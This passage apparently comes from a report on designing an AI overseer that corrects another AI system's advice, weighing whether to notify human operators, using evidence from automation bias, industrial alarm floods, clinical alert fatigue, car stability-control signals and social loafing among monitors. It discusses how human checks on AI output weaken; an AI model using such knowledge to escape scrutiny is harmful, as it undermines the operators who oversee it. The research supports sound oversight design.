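In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withholding an AI system's less reliable predictions from clinicians partly offset the harm that wrong predictions did to their treatment decisions. But when clinicians learned that the system had abstained, they made significantly more false-negative errors, missing problems that were present.

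One possible explanation is that the clinicians took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A grid operator could make the same mistake after an overseer withheld advice about an overloaded line. A notice reading "No recommendation available" would encourage this mistake, and "Recommendation withheld because it broke a safety rule. The line is still overloaded" would make it less likely, though the study did not compare wordings.

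The clinician study also shows why an employer should look at more than overall accuracy. A notice could reduce total errors while increasing the most dangerous kind. If a missed infection does far more harm than an unnecessary test, patients could end up worse off.

### Explanations and marks of uncertainty

An overseer could also explain why it doubts a recommendation, or mark the doubtful parts. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of marking an AI system's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, four right and four wrong. Everyone saw the same text. One group had no information about uncertainty, and the others had one of the following:

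- a single score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the model's reasoning, with a score for each step
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain

Participants could also search the web or open links to check the answer. None of the three formats (shaded words, a single score and a diagram) reliably improved accuracy. The shaded words made people more likely to agree with the model. The single score and the diagram didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked less elsewhere, and seem to have relied on the scores instead.

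This result is discouraging for designers who expect more detail to make operators more careful. The diagram was the format most like an explanation, and it reduced the behavior most likely to expose an error. An overseer that displayed its reasoning in a similar way might lead a nurse to study the diagram instead of looking up the patient's weight.

The result may not apply directly to an overseer, because the marks came from the model that wrote the answers, and such models are often confident when they are wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept those flaws to reflect current methods. An overseer that compares a recommendation with a patient's record has separate evidence, so its marks could be much more accurate. The questions were also too hard for most people without medical training, which may be why accuracy didn't improve. A pharmacist checking a dose would have more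 knowledge with which to judge the advice.

Earlier research has also given mixed results. Villavicencio and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made no difference or led people to rely more on wrong advice. In another study, people who saw each step of a language model's work became more critical, but they had more to take in and their decisions were no better. Wording can matter too. The phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. The more impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

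Explanations seem to help most when the reader can see the mistake in them, as when the business users noticed that an AI system had tested only one price.

This is another reason for an overseer to use specific messages rather than confidence scores. Suppose a notice reads "Dose reduced because the record gives the patient's weight as 18 kilograms". If the patient is an adult, the doctor can see at once that the record is wrong and the alteration probably is too. No experiment described here compared the two kinds of message for altered advice, so an employer would need to test them with its own staff.

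### When notices reduce errors

The invented example shows how much notices could help if operators responded well to them. Suppose operators catch 10% of the unmarked errors that reach them and 60% of the marked ones. These rates are assumptions, and no study has measured them for altered advice.

If overseer A alters advice silently, operators catch 10% of the 24 errors that reach them, and 21.6 remain. If it sends notices, the 19 false alterations are marked, and operators catch 60% of them, leaving 7.6. The 5 errors the overseer missed are still unmarked, so operators catch only 10% of those, leaving 4.5. In total, 12.1 errors remain.

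But operators may also undo some of the 45 good corrections. Notices prevent 9.5 errors with overseer A, so they stop being worthwhile once operators undo more than 9.5 of those corrections, or about 21%.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| False alterations | 19 | 2 |
| Missed errors | 5 | 5 |
| Errors left with silence | 21.6 | 6.3 |
| Errors left with notices, if operators undo no good corrections | 12.1 | 5.3 |
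| Errors that notices prevent | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of good corrections operators can undo before notices increase errors | 21% | 2% |

With overseer B, notices prevent only one error, because there are two false alterations to catch. If operators undid one of the 45 good corrections, the benefit would be gone. In general, the share of good corrections that operators can undo before the benefit is gone is *F*(*m* − *s*) / *R*, where *F* is the number of false alterations, *R* is the number of good corrections, *m* is the share of marked errors that operators catch and *s* is the share of unmarked errors they catch.

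The limits depend heavily on how well the marks work. If a notice raised the share of errors that operators catch from 10% to only 20%, the limit would fall to about 4% for overseer A and 0.4% for overseer B. This less favorable case is plausible because uncertainty marks did not reliably improve accuracy.

The calculation also assumes that notices don't affect how carefully operators check unmarked advice. If operators came to treat unmarked advice as safe and caught none of the errors in it, an extra half an error would get through with either overseer. Overseer A's limit would fall only from 21% to 20%, but overseer B's would fall from about 2% to about 1%.

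To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume that operators who catch a false alteration always go back to the adviser's sound recommendation, that operators never reject good advice when the overseer is silent, and that every error does the same amount of harm. The last assumption is the least realistic. If each false alteration did ten times as much harm as one of the adviser's own errors, the limit for overseer B would rise from about 2% to about 22%.

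Notices are most useful when an overseer has started to do more harm than good. In the earlier case, where the adviser improved and overseer A did not, notices would prevent about 10 errors. They would still reduce errors even if operators undid all 9 good corrections.

Research gives some reason to suspect that operators would undo too many good corrections. In the earlier experiment on overruling an AI system, people introduced more errors than they corrected. If operators treated an overseer's alterations the same way, notices would increase errors. But the people in that experiment were overruling ordinary advice, and they had no notices to show them which recommendations most needed checking.

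An employer could measure these rates in a simulator by giving operators a mixture of good corrections and false alterations, with and without notices. Justifying notices would take far more testing for a good overseer than for a poor one. If operators undid none of 13 good corrections, the employer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below overseer A's limit of 21%. To be equally confident that it was below overseer B's limit of about 2%, the employer would need to see operators undo none of about 135 good corrections.

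## How many notices operators can take before they stop reading them

Those calculations assume that operators read the notices. Accidents at process plants showed that people stop responding to signals when too many arrive or too few matter, and the industry now sets numerical limits on alarms. Hospitals have measured how often doctors dismiss automated alerts. The US road safety regulator has had to decide whether cars should alert drivers when an automatic safety system intervenes. None of this evidence concerns altered AI advice, but it gives some idea of how an extra signal burdens the person who receives it.

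### Benchmark rates for alarms

Most of the limits come from three documents. ISA-18.2 is the American standard for alarm management, IEC 62682 is the international one, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, an industry body based in Britain. The second edition of IEC 62682 dates from December 2022, and the fourth edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, dates from 2024. According to ISA, the ISA-18.2 committee was starting work on a third edition in late 2022, but the 2016 edition was still the latest in ISA's list of publications in mid-2026.

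The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects the main benchmarks for large plants with a central control room. It predates the current IEC and EEMUA editions.

| | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
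| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA and IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No set figure |

An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. It ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

These numbers come more from experience than from experiments. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, they are based largely on the practice of the companies on the committees, and all three documents treat 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, traces much of EEMUA 191 to a report on alarm systems that the UK's safety regulator published in the 1990s.

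The target is based on the time it takes to handle an alarm. An operator has to notice the alarm, investigate it, decide what to do, act, and then watch the plant to see whether the action worked. Chemical Engineering describes one alarm every ten minutes, or about 150 a day, as probably acceptable because the operator can still do the rest of the job.

For short periods, operators can work much faster than that. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes a test in which professional operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. Alarms began to queue at 30 in ten minutes, which leaves 20 seconds for each. The long-term target is about a thirtieth of that rate.

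Many plants exceed the recommended alarm rate. Atkinson puts the industry average at two to four alarms every ten minutes, or 12 to 24 an hour. An overseer's notices would often reach operators who already receive more alarms than the standards recommend.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On the morning of July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and about five hours later an explosion there injured 26 people. According to the official investigation, two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly, each would still have faced about 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the rate that now counts as an alarm flood.

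Most of the alarms appeared as high priority, although many were only informative, and nothing set the safety-critical ones apart. Human Factors 101 concludes that the operators missed key information that could have prevented the explosion.

Besides the alarms, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists as causes a valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and a decision to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control room's graphics gave no overview of the process, so the operators had little besides the alarms to work from. An operator whose main screen shows the state of the grid or the patient can safely miss more messages.

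The regulator recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor, and not making the ultimate safety of a plant depend on an operator's response to an alarm. An employer could apply the second recommendation to overseers by adding protection beyond a notice wherever a false alteration could kill someone.

Operators can also learn to ignore alarms on ordinary days, without a flood of them. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing from an oil and gas group that works on human performance, reports that operators routinely ignored alarms at an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people on September 25, 1998. They received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident. The daily figure is about 12.5 to 17 an hour, barely above the rate that the standards call manageable.

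### Suppressed alarms stay visible on request

Plants suppress some unwanted alarms, so the operator gets no signal even though the condition still exists. The IChemE Safety Centre's guidance gives three ways of doing this. An operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm for a limited time. Engineers can program the system to suppress an alarm in certain plant states, such as a low-flow alarm on a deliberately stopped pump. Staff can also take an alarm out of service, for instance while they repair a sensor.

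ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 require that operators still be able to see which alarms are suppressed. These alarms don't interrupt operators, but they appear in a list that operators can call up. Without the list, an operator might take a quiet panel as evidence that nothing is wrong.

This is a closer precedent for a silent overseer than the rules on alarms themselves, because it covers information that the operator doesn't need now but may need later. A list of recent alterations that the operator can open at any time would follow the same principle, but a record that only engineers can read would not.

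Shelving also differs from silent correction in that the operator chooses to do it and the alarm comes back when the time runs out. An employer could offer the same arrangement for notices, so that nobody would have to decide in advance between constant messages and permanent silence. For example, a grid operator in the middle of an emergency might shelve low-priority notices for 30 minutes, after which they would reappear as a short list.

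### How often doctors override alerts

Doctors override most drug alerts. In a much-cited early review, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%. Clinicians also overrode almost all of the allergy alerts counted in 2023. Like ranked alerts, these drug alerts are only loosely comparable to an overseer's notices.

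A high override rate does not prove that doctors have stopped reading alerts. Reviewers in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (Wong, Amato and colleagues, 2018) judged 2,448 overridden alerts and considered 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. But actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

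If operators accept 95% of an overseer's alterations without opening the original text, they may be ignoring the notices, or they may have seen that the changes were sensible. An employer can't tell which from the acceptance rate alone, but could find out by planting a few false alterations in simulator sessions and seeing whether operators catch them.

Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, examined why clinicians stop responding to alerts. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians, covering drug alerts and reminders about recommended care. One possible explanation was that clinicians were overloaded by too much work or too many uninformative alerts. The other was that they gradually got used to a particular alert and stopped reacting to it.

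Clinicians' acceptance fell as the number of alerts rose, but the number of patients they saw made no difference. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. About a quarter of drug alerts and a third of reminders repeated something the clinician had already seen for the same patient within the year.

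Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians gradually tired of a new reminder, which suggests that a useful message can stay useful. But the study was observational, and patients with complicated illnesses trigger more reminders and may also give doctors better reasons to decline them.

Suppose an adviser recommends the same wrong dose every morning, and the overseer corrects it each time. A nurse who has seen the first notice gains little from the next six. To apply the result about repeats, the overseer could send one notice and add later corrections to it as a count, sending a new message only if the dose, the reason or the patient's condition changes.

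### Volume, irrelevance and false alarms

Alarm fatigue has at least three causes. People may get more signals than they have time for, the signals may be accurate but require no action, or the signals may be wrong. The remedies differ, since sending irrelevant messages less often doesn't make them relevant.

By the end, the main problem at Milford Haven was volume, since nobody could have read 275 alarms in 11 minutes even if all of them had mattered. Ancker and colleagues' finding about repeated reminders suggests that the problem there was irrelevance, because a repeated reminder is usually correct but the clinician already knows the information in it.

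Field studies rarely separate the effect of the number of alerts from other reasons people ignore them. The alerts that replaced the Boston hospital's ranked system were more numerous, less relevant and easier to dismiss. Halving their number later did little to raise acceptance of the most severe ones, so volume was probably not the main problem. The Dutch intensive care trial reduced the number of alerts and improved their relevance at the same time, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

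False alarms have a more predictable effect, at least in the laboratory. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were real, so they ignored about three-quarters of the alarms when 75% were false.

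An overseer's notice is most worth opening when the alteration is wrong, because only then does the operator have something to fix. A more accurate overseer therefore gives operators less reason to open its notices. In the invented example, about 30% of overseer A's notices report wrong alterations, compared with about 4% of overseer B's. If operators opened notices at those rates, and could not tell good alterations from bad ones without opening them, they would open the notices for about 6 of overseer A's 19 false alterations in every 1,000 recommendations. With overseer B, which makes two false alterations in every 1,000 recommendations, they would open a notice of a false alteration about once in every 12,000 recommendations.

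The earlier estimate of what notices can achieve assumed that operators catch 60% of marked errors. With overseer A, matching would lower that to 30% at best. Notices would then stop being worthwhile once operators undid about 8% of the overseer's good corrections, instead of 21%. These figures extrapolate far from a laboratory result, because people in the laboratory could only answer or ignore an alarm, while operators have text they can read. If a notice gave the reason for the change, an operator could spot some false alterations without opening anything.

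Operators may disagree about which notices are useful, which would make it harder to cut irrelevant ones by asking them. Atkinson tested a questionnaire from EEMUA 191 that asks operators to put each alarm into one of five categories: required action, required a check, noted, of little use, or a nuisance. Qualified operators from a UK plant worked through scripted faults in a realistic simulator, so everyone in a session saw the same alarms in the same order.

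Thirteen operators rated 28 alarms in one scenario, and six rated 23 in the other. Atkinson measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The scores were 0.18 and 0.20, far below the 0.8 that researchers usually want. All 13 operators agreed that one alarm required action, but another alarm received every rating from "action" to "nuisance". The questionnaire didn't explain what the categories meant, which may account for some of the disagreement. Even so, an employer should not drop a kind of notice because two or three operators find it useless.

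Cutting signals also has a drawback. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, reviewed published attempts to reduce alarms in control rooms and found them less successful than people had expected, apparently because the reductions deprived operators of information. An alarm that requires no action can still help an operator work out what is happening, which is another reason to move notices to a less prominent place on the screen instead of deleting them.

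### Telling drivers that stability control has stepped in

Regulators have argued over nearly the same question about cars. Electronic stability control compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to return it to the course the driver is steering. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made the system compulsory in new cars, it had to decide whether the car should also alert the driver when the system intervened.

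NHTSA (2007) examined 28 vehicles with stability control, and all of them already appeared to give a visual signal when the system activated, usually a flashing symbol. The agency doubted that the signal was needed, because it expected stability control, like anti-lock brakes, to keep the car steadier whether or not the driver knew it was working.

It had also tested the signals in a driving simulator that reproduced wet pavement. When the system intervened, some drivers saw a flashing light, some saw a steady light, some heard only a sound, and some got no signal.

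| Signal | Looking at the instrument panel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None or a steady light | Typically one glance | Comparison groups |
| Flashing light | More likely to look, typically two glances | No significant difference in loss of control, road departures or collisions |
| Sound only | Glances about twice as long | About twice as many road departures, statistically significant for older drivers |

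The flashing light got the drivers' attention, as designers intend a signal to do, but it did so while they were trying to avoid a crash. NHTSA said that it could not logically require something that drew drivers' eyes from the road at such a moment. However, the extra glances did no measurable harm.

Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, wanted the rule to require both a light and a sound, or at least wanted more research before NHTSA decided against them. Its engineers had found in tests that the warnings alerted them to slippery roads, so a driver could slow down before reaching a real hazard. NHTSA replied that the group had supplied no data, and that the light in those tests might have been flashing for traction control, a related system that limits wheelspin and often shares the same symbol. The agency agreed that a warning about a slick surface makes sense while the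 car is traveling more or less straight, but objected to one in the middle of a skid.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, thought the signal was unnecessary and possibly distracting, and that it might annoy drivers into switching off stability control. An annoying notice can likewise lead control room operators to persuade their managers to disable the overseer.

Toyota's cars used a flashing light and a sound together, and the company asked NHTSA whether it could keep using both. It suggested that drivers in the sound-only group had looked down for so long because they were searching for a light that explained the noise. NHTSA had not tested the combination. It answered that Toyota had no data showing that adding a light would solve the problem, and it discouraged the sound but did not forbid it.

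A fourth group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, accepted a steady light but opposed a flashing one, which it feared could make drivers panic or think the system had broken down. If a panicking driver stopped steering, stability control would have no intended path to follow. The group also complained that the part of the study NHTSA relied on had only 20 participants. NHTSA defended its sample sizes as statistically valid. But a moderate increase in crashes could easily go undetected among so few people, so the study could not show that a flashing light is harmless.

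NHTSA decided neither to require nor to ban the signal, and said that only strong statistical evidence of a benefit or a harm would change that decision. It was already analyzing a follow-up experiment that compared a light flashing during the intervention with one that appeared immediately afterward. When the agency later wrote rules for heavy trucks and buses, the manufacturer Daimler argued that a signal might make drivers more cautious, and noted that European rules required one. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems for Heavy Vehicles* (2015) again allowed the signal without requiring it. Eight years after its first decision, the agency still had no data suggesting that drivers with a signal performed better.

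NHTSA was much stricter about telling drivers that stability control was not fully available. Cars must show a yellow light for as long as the system has a fault. If the carmaker provides an off switch, a separate light must stay on while the driver has the system switched off. NHTSA refused to let carmakers show the fault symbol when the driver had only turned the system off, because drivers could not have told the two conditions apart. It also confirmed that the "off" light need not come on every time a car reverses, because drivers would find that a nuisance and might mistake it for a malfunction.

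Stability control is a good comparison for corrective alterations that are right and urgent, since the person has nothing to do and little attention to spare. It is less useful for judging false alterations, because a driver cannot reject what the brakes have just done. The experiment therefore could not measure whether notices help operators catch the overseer's mistakes, which is the main benefit supporters claim for them. The follow-up experiment's idea of waiting until the intervention is over is still useful, since a notice about a routine correction could appear once the operator has dealt with the emergency.

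### Notices per hour

Suppose one operator position receives 1,000 recommendations a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, and Overseer A alters 64 of them. If each alteration produces a notice, the operator would get about 2.7 notices an hour. The target for alarms is about one every ten minutes, or six an hour, so the notices alone would use 44% of it.

The table adds three cases from earlier. The last uses the rate at which the Greek grid assistant withheld answers on numerical test tasks after the researchers removed one step from its design.

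| | Alterations per 1,000 recommendations | Notices per hour | Share of the six-an-hour target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer B | 47 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Overseer A | 64 | 2.7 | 44% |
| Overseer A after the adviser gets worse | 196 | 8.2 | 136% |
| Greek assistant without the condensing step | 455 | 19.0 | 316% |

The target covers all of a console's alarms, so Overseer A's 2.7 notices an hour have to be added to the alarms operators already get. A plant that exactly meets the target would go from 6 signals an hour to 8.7. A plant at the low end of the industry average would go from 12, already the most that operators can manage over the long term, to 14.7. That is within the range at which operators in the Australian gas plant routinely ignored alarms.

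The average also depends on when the recommendations arrive. If all 1,000 came during one eight-hour shift, overseer A would produce 8 notices an hour. In an emergency, the adviser might make three recommendations a minute. If the overseer altered 40% of them, the operator would get 12 notices in ten minutes, which would count as an alarm flood even without the plant's own alarms.

How long each notice takes matters as much as how many there are. Professional operators in the test needed 19 to 26 seconds for an alarm. At that rate, 64 notices would take 20 to 28 minutes of a 24-hour day. If the operator spent two minutes comparing versions each time, the total would be more than two hours, and at the ten minutes that the alarm target allows, it would be almost 11 hours.

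A few rules may produce most of the notices. The IChemE Safety Centre recommends that plants start with their "bad actors", the alarms that go off often and unnecessarily, because fixing a few of them can remove much of the total. If 30 of overseer A's 64 daily notices came from one rule that converts units, putting those only in the record would nearly halve the number operators receive without hiding any changed dose.

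### Why a quiet mark costs less than an alarm

These calculations treat every notice as an alarm, but most notices don't need to be alarms. An alarm makes a sound or flashes, interrupts the operator and usually requires acknowledgment. A small mark beside the altered text does none of this. Operators see it while reading the recommendation, which they would read anyway, so they don't have to leave another task or work out what the mark refers to.

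Marks could take operators much less time than alarms. Assuming a glance at a mark takes two seconds, 64 marks would take about two minutes a day, compared with 20 minutes or more for 64 alarms. Operators will also spend time reading some of the originals, but they can choose which ones to open and when.

A mark also adds nothing to the alarm list, where informative messages would weaken operators' trust in the list. The air traffic controllers who watched replays had a related problem because the notice of a collision-avoidance instruction looked almost the same as an urgent warning. A silent mark in a neutral color, placed where alarms never appear, should avoid both problems. The driving experiment gives some support for leaving out the sound, since people who heard an unexplained noise spent longer looking for its meaning.

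People overlook quiet marks. Airline crews missed changes in the small labels that showed the autopilot's mode, even though the labels were always in view. Operators are more likely to notice a mark next to the advice, because they are already reading there, but a hurried operator may read only the dose. Alterations that the operator must know about within minutes, such as the withheld switching advice, still need an alarm.

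A mark must also be fairly rare to be useful. Overseer A would mark about one recommendation in 16, so an operator would notice the difference between marked and unmarked advice. At the Greek assistant's worst rate, nearly half of all recommendations would carry a mark, and operators would soon stop noticing it. At that rate, engineers should repair the adviser or the overseer rather than redesign the mark.

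## Whether a visible overseer makes operators less watchful

If marks on altered advice are rare enough to stand out, most advice will be unmarked, and operators may assume that unmarked advice is safe. They may also check everything less carefully once they know an overseer is checking it too. Employers add an overseer as a second layer of protection, but it can weaken the first, the operator's own judgment.

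Psychologists call one form of this reduced watchfulness social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Several experiments have found it among people who monitor automated systems. Most of these experiments used a human partner, and the results for machine partners are mixed.

### What a second checker should add

Suppose one inspector finds 70% of faults. A second, equally good and working independently, would find 70% of the remaining faults, bringing the total to 91%, and a third would bring it to 97.3%. Cymek (2024) uses these figures in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* to explain why two radiologists often read the same mammogram.

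The calculation fails if each inspector relaxes because the others are there. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite an estimate by Scott Sagan, who studies accidents in hazardous organizations. If each additional person made the others about 15% less reliable, a crew of two or three would still do better than one person, but a larger crew would eventually do worse.

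Social loafing is more likely when a partner performs well, when both people do the same work, and when nobody can tell who contributed what. All three conditions can apply to an operator who works with a good overseer.

Even so, operators would have to become much less watchful to offset the benefit of a working overseer. In the invented example, 50 of the adviser's 1,000 recommendations are bad, and overseer A reduces the errors that reach the operator to 24. If operators then stopped checking altogether, all 24 would get through. That would be worse than having no overseer only if operators working alone would have caught more than 26 of the 50 errors, or 52%. For overseer B, which lets 7 errors through, the figure is 86%.

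### When software watches the gauges

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch four gauges and press a button at certain points on a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but said the gauges were always accurate.

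The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those 6, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave 6 wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the gauges or the map showed the errors.

Students with the aid still performed better overall, with about 89 correct responses to the 100 events, compared with 84. They underestimated its reliability, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. Yet they missed more events than the other group, so publishing an overseer's accuracy may not be enough to keep operators alert.

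In a further experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone, all with the monitoring aid. The crews did no better than the individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of 6 unannounced events and followed 3.25 of 6 wrong instructions.

The experiment does not establish that the crews were loafing, because the researchers did not measure how often each person looked at the gauges. The co-pilots also had to work on 75 multiplication problems, which may have left them little time to monitor anything.

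### Partners in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers in Berlin later measured checking directly. Their participants worked in a simulated control room, where an automated system diagnosed the state of chemical reactors. Participants could verify each diagnosis by clicking to see the raw readings, but they had two other tasks to do at the same time.

According to Cymek and colleagues, Domeinski and colleagues (2007) found that people checked less and were more likely to miss failures when they believed a crewmate was monitoring the same system. But people working alone checked nearly everything, so the experiment could not show whether two people together did better than one.

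The 2016 experiment did make that comparison, with 36 participants who each saw 144 diagnoses in 48 minutes. Those working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, and those with a partner checked 85. Together, the two partners checked 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person alone. People with a partner also checked slightly less as time went on, while people working alone checked slightly more.

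These participants could not see what their partners had checked. They checked less just because they knew someone else was responsible too.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek found that people with a partner detected 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and that pairs together did no better than one person. The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance. They checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. In an earlier experiment with 46 people, reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had found that expecting such feedback reduced the effect.

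### A robot that inspects first

An experiment with a robot is closer to the case of an automated overseer. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects it had found. Participants used the mouse to move a small clear window over each blurred image, which let the researchers record where they looked and for how long.

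In the first three-quarters of the experiment, the robot marked every defect. In the last quarter it missed five. Participants with the robot found an average of 3.30 of these five, compared with 4.23 for those working alone.

Both groups searched nearly all of each board and took about the same time. Both said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot looked at the boards without paying full attention to what they saw. If so, an employer could not detect the problem by recording how long operators spend on each recommendation or whether they open the original text.

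The result rests on only five defects, and the robot didn't inspect anything. Besides social loafing, another possible explanation is that participants with the robot had worked for about an hour without seeing an unmarked defect, so they may have stopped expecting any. A good overseer could have the same effect on operators.

In a similar experiment with 57 people, Cymek found less reason for concern. Participants searched simulated mammograms for a hidden letter. Some saw marks from a supposed first inspector, who was accurate for the first three-quarters of the experiment and then missed all nine targets in the last quarter. Participants who saw these marks found 3.05 of the nine on average, and those working alone found 3.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with the first inspector also marked fewer harmless spots by mistake (0.42 on average, compared with 1.58).

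In Cymek's earlier experiment in a simulated chemical plant, people checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's results. Unlike the mammogram search, that task required people to do several things at once. The contrast suggests that busy operators are most at risk, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

There is also some evidence that working with AI makes people feel more responsible. In the first study in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered discrimination in the processing of bank loans. They rated their responsibility at 48 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI system and 41 when it was a person. But the circuit-board experiment showed that feeling responsible doesn't guarantee careful checking.

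People who use AI agents to write software face the same problem when another AI system reviews the code or commands. If the reviewer is nearly always right, they may approve whatever it passes without reading it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) shows that human checking can be weak even without an automated reviewer. Its 36 participants supervised AI agents, ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

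An employer therefore can't assume that operators would have caught an error without the overseer. To measure how much an overseer reduces operators' watchfulness, the employer would need to test similar operators without one.

### Whether silence avoids the problem

Even if notices make operators rely on the overseer, correcting advice silently may not prevent this. Operators who learn about the overseer in training can become less watchful without ever seeing a notice. The participants in the simulated chemical plant did when they knew only that they had a partner.

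Other experiments give more support to not telling operators about alterations. Cymek also tested 60 people on the mammogram task without passing the first inspector's marks to the second. Second inspectors searched for as long as people working alone and found about as many targets. An earlier experiment in which people checked chemicals one after the other had the same result. An overseer and an operator also work one after the other, so these experiments match their situation more closely than those in which partners monitored a system at the same time.

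They differ from silent correction, however, because the second inspectors saw the original images, with every target still there to find. An operator with a silent overseer sees advice after the overseer has already removed most of the errors.

That matters because people are worse at finding things they rarely encounter. This low-prevalence effect is a known problem in breast cancer screening, where there are about 3 to 5 cancers in every 1,000 cases. Overseer B reduces errors from 50 to 7 in every 1,000 recommendations, which makes them almost as rare as cancers in screening. Even an operator who has never heard of the overseer could stop looking for errors after months of almost perfect advice.

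So keeping the overseer silent removes one reason for operators to relax but leaves at least two others. None of these experiments compared a silent overseer with one that sends notices, so they can't show which would make operators less watchful.

### Unmarked advice that looks verified

Notices also create a problem that researchers discovered while studying fake news. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a website attaches warnings to only some false headlines. In their first experiment, with 5,271 people, the warnings made readers believe the unmarked headlines more.

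David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that this inference is "actually perfectly rational". A reader can't tell whether an unmarked story has passed a check or is still waiting for one, so the lack of a warning is some evidence that the story is true.

In the invented example, 5% of recommendations are bad without an overseer. With overseer A, 936 of 1,000 recommendations carry no mark, and only 5 of those (about 0.5%) are bad, so an operator can likewise sensibly check unmarked advice less often. The danger is that the operator may keep doing so after the overseer gets worse.

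Later research has partly confirmed the effect. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people who saw labels on AI-generated images were more likely to believe misleading claims that came with unlabeled, human-made images. The paper notes that Altay and Gilardi found no such effect when they tested AI labels on headlines. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that the effect persists after researchers explain the labeling policy to participants. If that holds for operators, telling them in training that unmarked advice can still be wrong may not help much.

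People can also trust the marks too much. Horne and Nevo (2025) ran three experiments with 1,313 people for *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* and found that readers relied on warning labels even when the labels were incorrect. An operator might similarly accept an incorrect alteration because the notice makes the advice look corrected.

All of this research concerns news and images, not advice to trained operators. The circuit-board experiment comes closest to a workplace test, since its participants overlooked unmarked defects on boards that a robot had supposedly checked. But it can't separate the effect of the missing marks from the effect of having a partner.

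Pennycook and colleagues found that when they also put "Verified" tags on true headlines, readers no longer trusted unmarked headlines more than they otherwise would. The tags work because they separate headlines that have passed a check from those that nobody has checked.

When an overseer checks every recommendation, a label can't separate checked advice from unchecked advice. If the overseer put "Verified" on everything it left unchanged, the tag would also appear on the 5 errors it missed, and operators might trust those errors even more. A narrower label would be safer. The Greek grid assistant, for example, could display "Figures match the data. Relevance to your question not checked."

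### A failing overseer that looks like an improving adviser

Operators may judge how well the adviser is doing by the number of notices they receive. This works as long as the overseer stays the same, but the number can mislead them if the overseer gets worse.

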